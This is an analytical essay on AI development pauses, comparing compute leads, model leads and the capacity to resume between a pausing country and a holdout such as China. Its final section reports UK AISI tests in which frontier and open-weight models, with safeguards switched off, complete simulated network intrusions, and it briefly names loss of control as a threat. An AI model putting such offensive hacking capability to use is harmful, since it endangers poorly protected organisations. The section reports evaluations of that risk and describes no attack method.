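Unless it breaks down, an old chip does as much work as it did when new. But AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI, so after three years the same money buys about 2.2 times as much computing. Old chips also use scarce electricity less efficiently. Nvidia says its new Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation. A participant that stops buying chips can therefore lose its lead even if all its existing chips keep working.

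A participant can buy chips much more slowly and still add compute. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The world's total stock roughly tripled in 2025 to 20 million H100-equivalents, so buyers added about 13 million that year. If they spent the same amount the next year on chips that were 30% more cost-effective, they would add about 17 million, and the stock would still nearly double. The effect on the lead would depend on how fast the holdout was buying.

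Lost revenue could cut purchases more sharply. Bayesian Investor (2026), a blogger estimating the financial costs of a pause, assumes that spending on AI training would at first fall by 90%, partly offset by other buyers attracted by cheaper computing time. The direct effect may be smaller than that figure suggests. If all five of the big American developers divide their compute as OpenAI does, research and training take up about three million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide, so a 90% cut would free 17% of the total. Other customers might well want these chips, since a shortage raised prices for computing time by about 30% in early 2026. Some of those customers could be in the holdout country, unless export rules stopped them from renting the chips.

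The effect on future investment is harder to estimate. Epoch AI argues in its work on lead times that investors tend to enlarge data centres in steps and check what each step earns before paying for the next. Under a pause, companies would have no stronger models to attract new customers. Once the holdout had a model as good as theirs, it could compete for their existing customers on price. Developers that lost revenue this way would find it harder to pay for the next generation of chips, even if the pause didn't limit how many they could buy.

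Build times delay the effect of all these decisions. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a large data centre typically takes 24 months to go from approval to running chips in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany. The comparison doesn't include China. Some projects go much faster, such as OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which had its first phase running in 13 months. According to Epoch AI, buying chips for an existing building takes about half a year, while building a new chip factory takes four to five years.

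Many of the data centres that opened during a one-year American pause would therefore be ones that companies had started before it. If companies stopped approving new sites on the first day, the shortage would appear mainly in the second and third years, when the pause might already be over. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late costs its owner about $550 million, or 5.5% of the centre's lifetime value.

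A holdout under export controls depends heavily on what it can make at home. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make the equivalent of 23 million H100s. Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor. About 430,000 of its 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled earlier or that smugglers brought in during 2025. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up that stockpile this year.

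The AI Futures Model gives an idea of how much AI progress would slow if a country stopped adding compute. With one forecaster's settings, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030 and superintelligence follows 1.33 years later. A member of the project reran the model with existing chips still working but no growth in compute for experiments or training after the start of 2027. The Automated Coder then arrived in 2039, twelve years after the freeze instead of three, and superintelligence took well over five more years.

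This is because most of the growth in research effort comes from new chips. Compute for experiments has been growing about threefold a year and the human workforce about twofold, though the project expects both to slow. Extra chips also help more than extra people in this model, so compute accounts for about 70% of the growth. If the chip stock stops growing, developers still have the chips they had before, so progress in methods doesn't slow immediately. It falls gradually towards 30% of the speed it would have had, and averages about 50% over the twelve years. Because training runs stop growing too, overall progress falls to about a quarter of what it would have been.

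The length of the delay depends heavily on when compute stops growing. If it stops at the start of 2029 instead, the Automated Coder arrives in March 2031, only about a year late, because developers have had two more years to add chips and are much closer to the milestone. A country that already has a large stock can therefore stop buying for a while with only a modest loss of progress. By the project's figures, a year without new chips would leave its research effort between a quarter and a third lower than it would otherwise be.

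Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) reach a stronger conclusion about growth in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They use the time horizon of the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In their model, better methods also come from investment in compute, so growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute. Taken literally, the horizon would stop growing if compute did. But they assume that AI cannot keep speeding up its own development through software alone. If it could, a side that had stopped buying chips would lose less than their model implies, provided it was still free to do the research.

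## How fast could paused developers move after the pause ends?

*Cruxes for overhang*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, describes two simple models of a restart. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a developer that paused for a year stays a year behind its original schedule. In the other, progress jumps to where it would have been without the pause, because chips and ideas accumulated in the meantime. AI Impacts thinks the truth lies between the two but doesn't know where.

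Whether a pause uses up a developer's lead depends on how we model progress after the pause. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and pauses for six months, while the follower continues at its usual speed and catches up. If the leader then resumes at its earlier speed, the two stay level. If its progress jumps when the pause ends, it is soon six months ahead again.

A jump is more likely if a lack of chips was the main limit on the developer's progress. AI Impacts asks how good a model developers could have trained in 2018 with a training run as large as GPT-4's. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, a developer whose chips multiplied during a pause could recover most of the lost progress at once. If it would have been much worse, then methods and experience matter too, and a pause delays some of those.

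AI Impacts expects a training run of 10^28 FLOP to go better for a developer that gained experience from one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier. AI progress also leads to further progress, since better models help with research, earn revenue, attract staff and produce useful data. A paused developer misses some of these benefits, which makes a full jump "even less realistic" in AI Impacts' view.

A government that lifts a limit in small steps releases the stored-up capability gradually, so a jump requires the limit to end suddenly. AI Impacts names one cause of a sudden end, a "Sputnik moment", when a rival's success frightens a government into changing course. A holdout whose model had just overtaken the best paused one could provide such a moment.

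### Have other technologies jumped after a pause?

The short answer in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* is no. The survey covered several hundred graphs of cost, output or performance from a database with 135 entries and from 21 of the group's own case studies. It looked for a steady trend, then a pause with an outside cause, then rapid growth as developers took advantage of inputs that had kept improving.

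The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and didn't properly resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed the jet engine for aircraft. Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, the record's annual increase jumped from 1.8 miles an hour to 164, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records*. But the burst lasted only two years and didn't quite bring the record back to its old trend. Few people were spending money on such cars, and with more at stake, someone might have fitted a jet engine years earlier.

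Other cases look even less like a jump in progress after restrictions end. Americans drank less after Prohibition ended in 1933 than before it began, which doesn't suggest that 13 years of better industrial methods had suddenly made alcohol much cheaper. Nuclear power was getting cheaper in the 1960s until tighter safety rules reversed the trend. Its advocates say looser rules could cut construction costs tenfold, to their earlier level, whereas recovering all the lost progress would make a reactor about a million times cheaper.

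AI Impacts suggests several reasons why jumps are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. American scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and allowed them again a year later under strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than before the halt. A ban also drives away investors and staff. And if the paused technology accounts for much of the demand for its main input, progress on that input slows too.

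This evidence is weaker than several hundred graphs might suggest, because the survey found only a handful of technologies that could show a jump, namely those that some outside event had stopped and that were later free to advance again. AI may also be a special case. A reader of AI Impacts objected that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, whereas the bottleneck for AI may be compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not frontier AI pauses.

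The survey partly answers this by noting that AI developers are among the biggest buyers of AI chips, so a pause would slow chip progress. The size of the slowdown would depend on the terms of the pause. If companies could keep serving customers, much of the demand would remain, and the holdout would keep buying chips in any case. AI therefore looks more likely to rebound than alcohol or nuclear power did, provided the paused developers keep the other things they need.

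### What a paused developer would restart with

Chips are the quickest of these to bring back into use. A developer that obeyed the AI Futures Project's quotas would be using 5% of its compute to make models more capable. If it went back to 50%, roughly the share OpenAI devotes to research and training, it would have ten times as much compute for this work without buying any chips. Under Gan's square-root rule, that would make its research about 3.2 times as fast. But the developer would have to take those chips away from paying customers, and the longer the pause lasted, the more businesses would depend on them.

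AI Impacts argues that investors can return soon after a ban ends, but that recruiting people who have left takes longer. If people expect a ban to last more than a few years, students choose other fields and researchers think about changing careers. This argument is based on incentives and doesn't estimate how quickly teams would break up. It implies that a pause with a near end date, or one in which the same people are paid to work on safety, should do much less harm to a team than an indefinite halt. Staff losses might also matter less once AI does most of the programming, since a company can store a model and run it again years later.

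The effect of unused methods is harder to estimate. Researchers barred from large training runs might spend the time on better algorithms, but AI Impacts doubts that this would produce much extra progress. The people who scale up training runs aren't necessarily good at inventing algorithms, and a company that could easily have improved its methods faster would presumably have done so already. Some methods also work only at large scale, so nobody can be sure they work until large training runs resume.

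An agreement could build up a stock of methods that are known to work but banned. Under Plan A, companies would research new algorithms and publish them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to implement. Forethought calls this a second overhang, since a country that broke the deal could adopt all the banned techniques almost at once. Every other country could do the same because the methods are public, so a restart would be faster for everyone but give nobody a lead. A developer could preserve a lead with methods it had kept secret, but only until others learned them.

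Paused developers can keep accumulating data if the pause covers only training and their models stay in use. They learn from conversations with customers what people ask for and where a model fails. They can also have their models generate training material to store for later, as the AI Futures Project expects some companies to do. A pause that also withdrew models from use would stop both. Once the holdout's models were as good as the paused developers' models, it could win some of their customers and the data those customers provide.

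Resumption capacity also depends on governments, which can combine compute spread across many companies into one project. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimated that the United States could have 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 if it spent the same share of its economy as it did on the Apollo programme, or about $244 billion a year. That would be enough for a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which was 500 times the largest run at the time of the estimate and about two years ahead of the trend.

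Much of the gain would come from pooling existing resources under one organisation. Berg and Ho think this would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, even without extra power supplies, and bring the trend forward by about a year. By the square-root rule, research would be a little over twice as fast. Their estimate of the number of chips may be low. According to Epoch AI's later figures, the United States already had around 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and it would pass 27 million a year earlier than Berg and Ho assumed even if its stock only doubled in 2026.

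Berg and Ho thought the electricity demand was manageable, although a single site would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They were more worried about steps that take time however many chips a project has. Before a much larger training run, developers do a series of smaller ones to check that their methods still work, and Berg and Ho suggest this may be partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. A country that paused for two years would have two years of such checks to get through. It would also have to persuade or compel rival companies to share their chips and code, a step the estimate leaves out.

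### How much time do the extra chips save?

Gan's model can be used to estimate the speed of a restart, or at least how much chips would contribute to it. The model covers what the AI Futures Project calls takeoff, the period between the Automated Coder and top-expert-dominating AI, which beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed. Compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year, which doubles research capacity under the square-root rule.

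Suppose a developer pauses at the Automated Coder and its compute keeps growing. Takeoff requires the same total amount of research after the pause as before it, but the developer now begins with more capacity. If its compute has grown k-fold during the pause, takeoff lasts

T = 12 log₂(1 + 1.83/√k) months

The 1.83 is 2^1.5 − 1, which makes T 18 months when k is 1. After a 12-month pause, k is 4 and T falls to 11.2 months.

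The table shows how long takeoff lasts after pauses of different lengths. Gan reports the results for 12 and 24 months with compute quadrupling each year, and the rest come from the formula. In every case, compute quadruples each year after the pause.

| Length of pause | Compute quadruples each year of the pause | Compute doubles each year of the pause | Compute frozen during the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
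| No pause | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 12 months | 11.2 | 14.4 | 18 |
| 24 months | 6.5 | 11.2 | 18 |
| 36 months | 3.6 | 8.6 | 18 |

The last column shows the model in which progress resumes at its old rate. A developer that freezes its chip stock for a year finishes takeoff a year late. The middle column is closer to what would happen if a developer kept its chip budget constant, which would nearly double its chip stock in the first year.

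Even with four times the compute, the developer makes up only part of the lost time. After a 12-month pause, it finishes in month 23.2, compared with month 18 without a pause, so it recovers about seven of the 12 months. After a 36-month pause, it recovers about 14 of the 36. The share falls as the pause gets longer because the developer can't save more than the 18 months that takeoff would have lasted.

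Paused developers also don't make up the lost time right away. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that the first milestone after the restart is delayed by the full length of the pause. With a 12-month pause, the halfway point on Gan's capability scale comes about six months late, and the end of takeoff about five months late. A participant that expects to regain its lead through faster research would therefore be weakest just after the restart, when it would most need to answer a rival.

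A developer that resumes after a pause doesn't have to use its extra capacity for speed. By Gan's calculation, a developer that starts a year late has four times as much compute, so it can repeat the original 18-month path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. It could use the difference for safety research. But a pause participant may feel it can't give up the speed if a holdout is close behind or already ahead.

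These figures assume that the team is ready on the first day. If it needs nine months to rebuild after a 12-month pause, takeoff ends 16.5 months after the restart instead of 11.2. Takeoff is delayed by only about five months because chips keep arriving while the company hires, but that delay cancels most of the time the extra chips had saved.

The formula also sets no minimum time for any step, so its shortest results are the least believable. Berg and Ho assume a large training run lasts 100 days. One such run would fill nearly all of the 3.6 months that remain after a three-year pause, and takeoff probably involves several generations of models. Developers with that much compute could shorten the runs, but they would still have to evaluate each model before building the next.

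### Who finishes first?

Gan applies the model to a 36-month pause in which the leader stays at the Automated Coder while a follower, six months behind, continues development in secret. The follower passes the leader after 12 months. The leader restarts at month 36 and still completes takeoff first, at month 39.6.

The follower loses because it slows down once it is in front. It no longer has anyone to copy, and its own research runs at 0.131 times the leader's speed at the same capability and date. By month 36 it has covered about a fifth of the capability scale. The leader, with 64 times the compute it had when it stopped, overtakes it less than two months after restarting. By then the follower has had the better model for about 26 months. Gan notes that such a lead could be valuable in itself if a country can use it before either side finishes.

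The result depends mostly on the figure of 0.131. It comes from Gan's fit to the one-year catch-up estimate and corresponds to a chip gap of about 58 to one, compared with a current American advantage of about seven to one. The table shows the results of Gan's equations for smaller gaps, with the same six-month lag and initial follower speed, and with both sides' compute quadrupling every year.

| Leader's chips against follower's | Leader's research speed against follower's | Follower passes the frozen model | Follower completes takeoff if the leader stays paused | Latest restart that lets the leader finish first |
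|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 to 1 | 7.6 times | Month 12 | Month 48 | Month 46 |
| 10 to 1 | 3.2 times | Month 8.6 | Month 35 | Month 30 |
| 7 to 1 | 2.6 times | Month 8 | Month 32 | Month 26 |

At ten to one, the follower completes takeoff a month before the leader's 36-month pause ends. At seven to one, a leader that pauses for 24 months still finishes first, but by less than two months. Gan's result therefore holds for a follower that does very little research of its own, and the chip counts suggest China could do more.

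It also depends on the leader continuing to add chips. If the leader's stock didn't grow during the 36 months and the follower's did, the leader would need its full 18 months after the restart. It would finish at month 54, six months after the follower, even though it began with 58 times as many chips.

But two of the model's simplifications favour the follower. In Gan's equations only the follower copies, though a leader that had fallen behind could also distill the follower's models or steal its methods. The equations also assume that the follower's compute can grow as fast as the leader's, which export controls might prevent because Huawei's output depends heavily on foreign memory.

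### How large could the overhang become?

The longer a pause lasts while chips accumulate, the faster AI could progress once it ends. Forethought estimates this effect for Plan A, which holds back software progress from around 2030 but lets compute grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, one that began in 2033 would be 25 times (5 × 5) as fast as it would be without the added compute. One that began in 2040, after four tenfold increases, would be about 600 times as fast.

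If the explosion would otherwise have taken a year, it would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. It would be slower under Gan's square-root rule. A hundredfold increase in compute would make research ten times as fast, shortening the year to about five weeks, and a ten-thousandfold increase would make it a hundred times as fast, shortening the year to about four days.

Both rules apply an estimate for modest changes in compute to a change of four orders of magnitude, and some steps can't be hurried. A reader of Forethought pointed out that if researchers have to wait a week for the result of an attempt, more chips won't shorten the wait. To fit a year of progress into a day, AI researchers would have to work around nearly every such delay immediately, with no time to test their workarounds. Another reader argued that AI currently gains deep new skills only when developers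 train a new model, so research would still have to wait for training however fast the models could think. The figure of 600 is better read as a measure of how much the chips could contribute if nothing else limited progress.

Even a much smaller speedup would help a participating country overtake a holdout, but it would leave people less time to study each model before the next one arrived. AI Impacts considers time most valuable when models are close to being dangerous and researchers can see more clearly what they are dealing with. A developer that rushes through that stage to regain its lead gives up some of the study time that the pause was meant to provide.

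Gan finds a case where fast catch-up lowers the risk. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff reduces that chance by 4.7 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything about safety. The developer waits with a fairly safe model and afterwards spends less time at each of the more dangerous capability levels. If the pause begins later than month 12.8, it raises the risk, because the developer waits with a more dangerous model. These results assume that the danger of building stronger models depends on how far capability advances, not how quickly. If rushing makes accidents disproportionately more likely, the early pause could also add risk. For this reason, agreements can try to limit or destroy the extra chips, though this reduces the ability to resume.

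A large overhang needn't preserve anyone's lead, either. In Plan A, the United States would hold 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20%. By the square-root rule, American research would then be only 1.3 times as fast as Chinese research, compared with 2.6 times at today's ratio, even though both countries could move far faster than they can now. Forethought adds that each country would keep some chips in "cold storage", with the United States holding 80% of them and China 8%, the same shares as before the deal. If both countries destroyed all their other chips when the agreement collapsed, the United States would regain its ten-to-one advantage, but both would have much less compute.

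## How do published catch-up estimates mix up the different leads?

Public claims about the American lead in AI often give a number of months without specifying whether it is a calendar lag or a catch-up time. We can't determine from either figure who would finish first after a restart. Five questions help distinguish these claims.

1. What does the follower have to match? It may be a model on public sale, a model the developer keeps back, or the leader's speed. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April, and Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that China would have to steal it to find out what it could do.
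2. Is the leader still moving? It may be going at full speed, going slowly or stopped.
3. Does diffusion continue? The leader may manage to cut some of it off.
4. Whose compute keeps growing? It may be both sides' or only one's.
5. When does the clock stop? Some estimates end when the two sides' models are equal, while others run until one side reaches a later milestone, such as superintelligence.

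### What a pause leaves unchanged

Scott Alexander's blog post *Pause For Thought*, on Astral Codex Ten, reports on a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous. None of them defended a plain six-month pause, partly because if America paused and China didn't, America would end up "exactly where we were before, except that China would have caught up".

This argument is about how long China's deployed models would take to match America's while America is paused, and it leaves out America's chips and unused research. The other objection Alexander reports is that hardware would keep improving during the pause, so AI would advance in "one giant jump" afterwards. If that happened, America wouldn't be exactly where it was before, because it would have better chips waiting and could win back part of its lead. China would have better chips too, but it would have been using them all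 along, so it would have less delayed progress to make. If the jump would be partial, as AI Impacts thinks, both objections are partly right.

The argument also assumes that China could catch up in six months, which it couldn't at the time. The open letter that asked for a six-month pause appeared in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, and no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until about May 2024. If American developers had paused when the letter appeared, China would still have been more than seven months short when the pause ended. According to Astral Codex Ten, most people also thought companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big training run, in which case the pause wouldn't have delayed the leader or helped China catch up.

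Some people in the debate preferred a "surgical pause", which would begin just before AI became dangerous and end just before the lead ran out. Alexander suggests, with joking precision, that if China were two years away, the West could pause for 1.9999 years. That is right if two years is the time China would need to catch up, but if it is only the calendar lag, the West could probably pause for longer. Alexander acknowledges that the West might not know how big its lead was.

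### How many months is a compute lead worth?

In the AI 2027 scenario, China "lags the US by 3-6 months through 2028", despite stealing American methods and finished models. Many readers thought this underestimated China. The AI Futures Project replied that "it all comes down to compute". It estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, and expected those shares to stay about the same through 2027.

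A five-to-one advantage in chips seems large for a lag of three to six months. The group explains this by assuming that China would pool chips equal to 10% of the world's compute in one national project, while the leading American company would have 15–20%. The American project would then have only 1.5 to two times as much compute as the Chinese one.

Alexander's November 2025 Astral Codex Ten post on China's "fast follow" strategy offers a rough way to convert such ratios into time, equating a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. He applies this to countries, but the same rate can be used to estimate the lead between projects.

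Anthropic's *2028* (2026) also makes the more ambitious claim that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead in frontier capabilities". They would have to close the loopholes in chip controls and stop Chinese developers from distilling American models. Anthropic cites a study estimating that stricter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

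| Compute ratio | What it compares | Lead, at one to two years per tenfold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5–2 to 1 | The leading American project and a pooled Chinese one, in AI 2027 | 2–7 months |
| 5 to 1 | The two countries' chips in 2024 | 8–17 months |
| 7 to 1 | The two countries' computing power in October 2026 | 10–20 months |
| 11 to 1 | The two countries after stricter controls | 12–25 months |

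The first and last rows are close to what the AI Futures Project and Anthropic claim. Neither presents this calculation, so the match may be a coincidence. But it suggests that much of the difference between three months and 24 months could come from one claim comparing projects and the other comparing countries.

Alexander's rate, at which a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years, applies only while the leader keeps adding chips. Presumably it reflects about how long leading developers take to increase the compute behind their best models tenfold. If the leader stopped buying chips, the follower would have to increase its own stock tenfold to catch up. That would take 2.8 years if its stock grew 2.25-fold a year, the rate AI 2027 projected for the world's chips.

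More researchers might make up for fewer chips. The AI Futures Project considers the possibility that China has two to four times as much talent, but dismisses it because in the group's model even a thousandfold increase in top researchers speeds up progress only 25-fold. But the advantage might matter between two projects with similar compute. If the same relationship held for small increases, two to four times the talent would make research 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast. By Gan's square-root rule, the American project's extra chips would make its research only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast.

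The group has better reasons for doubting that talent would put China ahead. American companies recruit from all over the world, and new methods soon leak from each country to the other. But the argument about leaks holds only if both countries keep making discoveries. During an American pause, China would have fewer new American methods to copy, while America could still copy China's.

Alexander's account of "fast follow" also relies heavily on diffusion. He thinks China could use smuggled chips and stolen American advances to keep the gap in models to one or two years, instead of four or five. The measured lag has been even shorter, averaging seven months from 2023 to 2025. If Alexander is even roughly right about the four or five years, the gap between today's models is a poor guide to how fast China could advance alone.

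The strategy focuses on applications, which none of the three leads measures. China would have a slightly worse model that was already "helping to run schools, optimize factories, and pilot drones". Alexander says he based this account mostly on personal conversations, but other sources support it. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI to boost a wide range of industries and services, not to build artificial general intelligence. Chan links this aim to national programmes such as "AI Plus". Anthropic likewise warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster.

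A holdout with this strategy could gain from a pause long before its models caught up. But most pause proposals let customers keep using existing models, so the participants could also work on applications during the pause.

### A lead over a rival that keeps moving

In the favourable scenario Anthropic describes, China doesn't match the major American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, a calendar lag of 12 to 24 months. Nobody pauses in this scenario, and the lead keeps growing because the United States moves at full speed while chip controls and a crackdown on distillation slow China down.

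Anthropic's paper, published in May 2026, put the American lead over China at "at least several months". If the lead was six months, China would have to advance at about 70% of American speed from then on for the lead to reach 12 months by the start of 2028. For the lead to reach 24 months by that date, China would have to advance at 8% of American speed, taking more than a year and a half to make the progress American developers make in seven weeks. If the deadline is the end of 2028, the required speeds are about 80% and 43%.

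The lower end of Anthropic's range therefore looks achievable, while the upper end would require Chinese progress to nearly stop or the lead to keep growing until late 2028. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, because they would hold back its Chinese competitors.

If the United States paused with a 12-month lead, China would need about 15 months to close it under Gan's simple formula, assuming diffusion supplied 41% of China's progress when the pause began. If diffusion supplied 80%, China would need 24 months.

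Anthropic expects a compute lead to become a model lead because developers with more chips can run more experiments and so find better methods. Under a strict pause, those experiments would have to wait until the restart.

The lag of three to six months in AI 2027 would be a much wider gap in capability than the same lag today, because it covers a period in which AI takes over AI research. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimated, with wide error margins, that superintelligence would arrive about a year after AI that could do any coding task as well as the best engineers. If progress were even over that year, a country three to six months behind would trail by a quarter to a half of the progress from that coding AI to superintelligence.

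### Has a paused country "burned" its lead?

The AI Futures Project released Plan A on 9 July 2026, after sharing it with the news site Axios, whose *First look* (2026) summed it up as a call to slow everything down. People can easily talk about different leads without noticing, as an exchange in the comments under the project's announcement shows.

In one branch of the scenario, China runs a secret AI project. Plan A's pause takes full effect in 2030, about a year before superintelligence would arrive in an all-out race, yet the secret project doesn't build superintelligence until about 2044. A reader asked why a year's work should take more than ten years. The reader also thought China would refuse to stay a year behind and would demand the right to build up to the American level, and asked whether that meant that after the pause "we've burned our entire lead".

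One of the scenario's authors replied that the secret project would have about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world would have about 200 million at the start of 2029, about half of them doing AI research. The author also denied that the lead would be gone. The author expected that by 2040, lie detectors and new ways of checking what AI systems are doing would make the United States very confident that China had no secret project, and that even without them, a project of that size would very likely be discovered.

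The reader was still unsure how the United States would keep a lead. If everyone agreed today to build nothing more powerful than Claude Mythos, China would presumably develop its own Mythos, and nobody could gain a new lead because Plan A makes all research public. The reader argued that if the deal then collapsed, dozens of labs might be able to create superintelligence, where before it might have been only Anthropic.

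The reader asked about deployed models and was right about them, since Plan A is designed to make them equal. The author was explaining why China couldn't pull ahead in secret, which depends on compute and detection. Both can be right, because China could have a model as good as Mythos and still be unable to get much further with 500,000 hidden chips.

The reader's second comment was about what happens if the deal collapses. The 500,000-chip figure doesn't help much with that, because China would no longer need to hide anything and could use all the chips it owned. The world has 400 times as many chips as the secret project, but in 2040 America's chips would outnumber China's by less than two to one. The "dozens of labs" would also need chips, so how many could compete would depend on who controlled the data centres.

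In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team put the chance that the deal would dissolve or become significantly weaker before 2040 at "more like 50%", compared with around 10% for a secret project reaching top-expert-dominating AI undetected by then.

The estimate that a secret project would need more than ten years is plausible, but it depends heavily on what the project is compared with. The secret project has 1/200 of the 100 million chips that would otherwise have been doing AI research. By the square-root rule, it would progress about 14 times more slowly, so a year's work begun in 2030 would take until 2044, as in the scenario. This is only a rough check, because the AI Futures Project uses a more detailed model.

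But the comment that gives the 10% figure compares the secret project with a leading lab, which had about 30 times as much compute before the deal. At that ratio, the same rule gives five and a half years. The better comparison depends on how much the leading labs duplicate each other's work. If they mostly make the same discoveries separately, a secret project has to repeat only one lab's research.

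The number of hidden chips also matters. The planners in Astral Codex Ten estimate that inspectors might fail to trace 1.5% of chips. That would be three million of the world's 200 million, six times as many as in the author's reply. If one project had them all, the square-root rule would cut the 14 years to about six. However, a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement believed that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If so, a secret project would also need a secret supply of replacements.

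Public research would also help a secret project. Such a project can copy new methods but not the addition of chips, so the planners would hold back new methods and have most progress come from adding chips.

The value of a secret project also depends on how capable everyone else's AI is. Replying to another reader, an author said that a hidden project with 100,000 chips wouldn't gain much of an advantage under Plan A, but might under a complete shutdown. Under Plan A, it would have to beat the very capable AI that everyone else is openly using, while after a shutdown it could overtake the rest of the world with much weaker AI.

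Confusing the leads could make an agreement look impossible when it isn't. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports one commentator's view that China won't accept staying behind and America will insist on staying ahead. Those demands conflict only if they concern the same lead. The two countries could have equally good models while the United States kept more chips. China might still refuse, because it would be at a disadvantage if the deal collapsed.

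The table sets out which leads each claim covers.

| Claim | Deployed-model lead | Compute lead | Resumption capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a pause, all is as before except that China has caught up (2023) | Measures it, and expects it to vanish | Leaves it out | Leaves it out, by assuming that nothing else changes |
| China stays 3–6 months behind (AI 2027) | Measures it, with both sides moving | Gives it as the reason for the lag | Leaves it out |
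| America could lock in 12–24 months (Anthropic) | Measures it, with both sides moving | Gives it as the main reason for the lead | Leaves it out |
| China accepts a gap of 1–2 years and bets on applications (Alexander) | Measures it, with both sides moving | Measures it, at 10 to 1 | Leaves it out |
| Plan A burns the American lead (the reader) | Measures it, and expects it to vanish | Leaves it out | Asks who could build superintelligence after a collapse, but not how fast |
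| A secret project would be too small to pull ahead (Plan A's author) | Leaves it out | Measures it for hidden chips only | Leaves out the chips China could use openly after a collapse |

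## Which lead matters for which security threat?

When a holdout catches up with a paused country's models, some security threats grow more than others. One good enough model might help a terrorist make a weapon, but a government needs a great many chips to watch a whole population with AI. The table shows what each of four kinds of threat depends on most.

| Threat | What it depends on most | What a participant's lead can do about it |
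|---|---|---|
| Misuse of one capable model | How good the holdout's models are, and who can get them | A deployed-model lead gives defenders time to prepare |
| Mass hacking, surveillance, military production and economic weight | Compute and adoption | A compute lead helps if the participant puts its chips to good use |
| A race to a decisive capability | Who advances fastest once the models are equal | Compute and resumption capacity help the participant finish first |
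| An accident or loss of control at the holdout | The holdout's own capabilities and care | Very little, unless the participant can step in |

### Misuse of one capable model

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that if AI with the skills of a good hacker or virologist spreads widely, terrorists will find it easier to cause a catastrophe. This danger depends on the best model terrorists can get, not on how many chips the model's home country owns. It therefore grows as the holdout's models improve, even if the participants' models are better.

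Some of the best evidence is about hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated computer networks. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step route through them that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the route.

By December, two OpenAI models had solved a harder network called Zero Energy in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers didn't plant a way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and cost of $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so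 the results show what the models can do, not what OpenAI lets customers do with them. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that this progress changes the risks for every organisation.

Open-weight models are some months behind the closed frontier at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that China's GLM-5.2 is four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for the open models of early and mid-2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 near the top of AISI's range for GLM-5.2.

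These lags compare typical performance, but an attacker may need to succeed only once. UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at The Last Ones in July. On average it reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test with 41 known software flaws, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so for about 20 flaws. Yet one of its ten attempts at The Last Ones succeeded, only about three months after AISI had reported the first success by any model. The simulated network has no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so the success is evidence of a threat to small, poorly protected organisations.

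Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying any of this, and Moonshot was about to publish its weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that developers can't enforce safeguards on a model once people have downloaded it. If a holdout publishes its best models, its progress therefore makes criminals and terrorists more capable, as well as its government.

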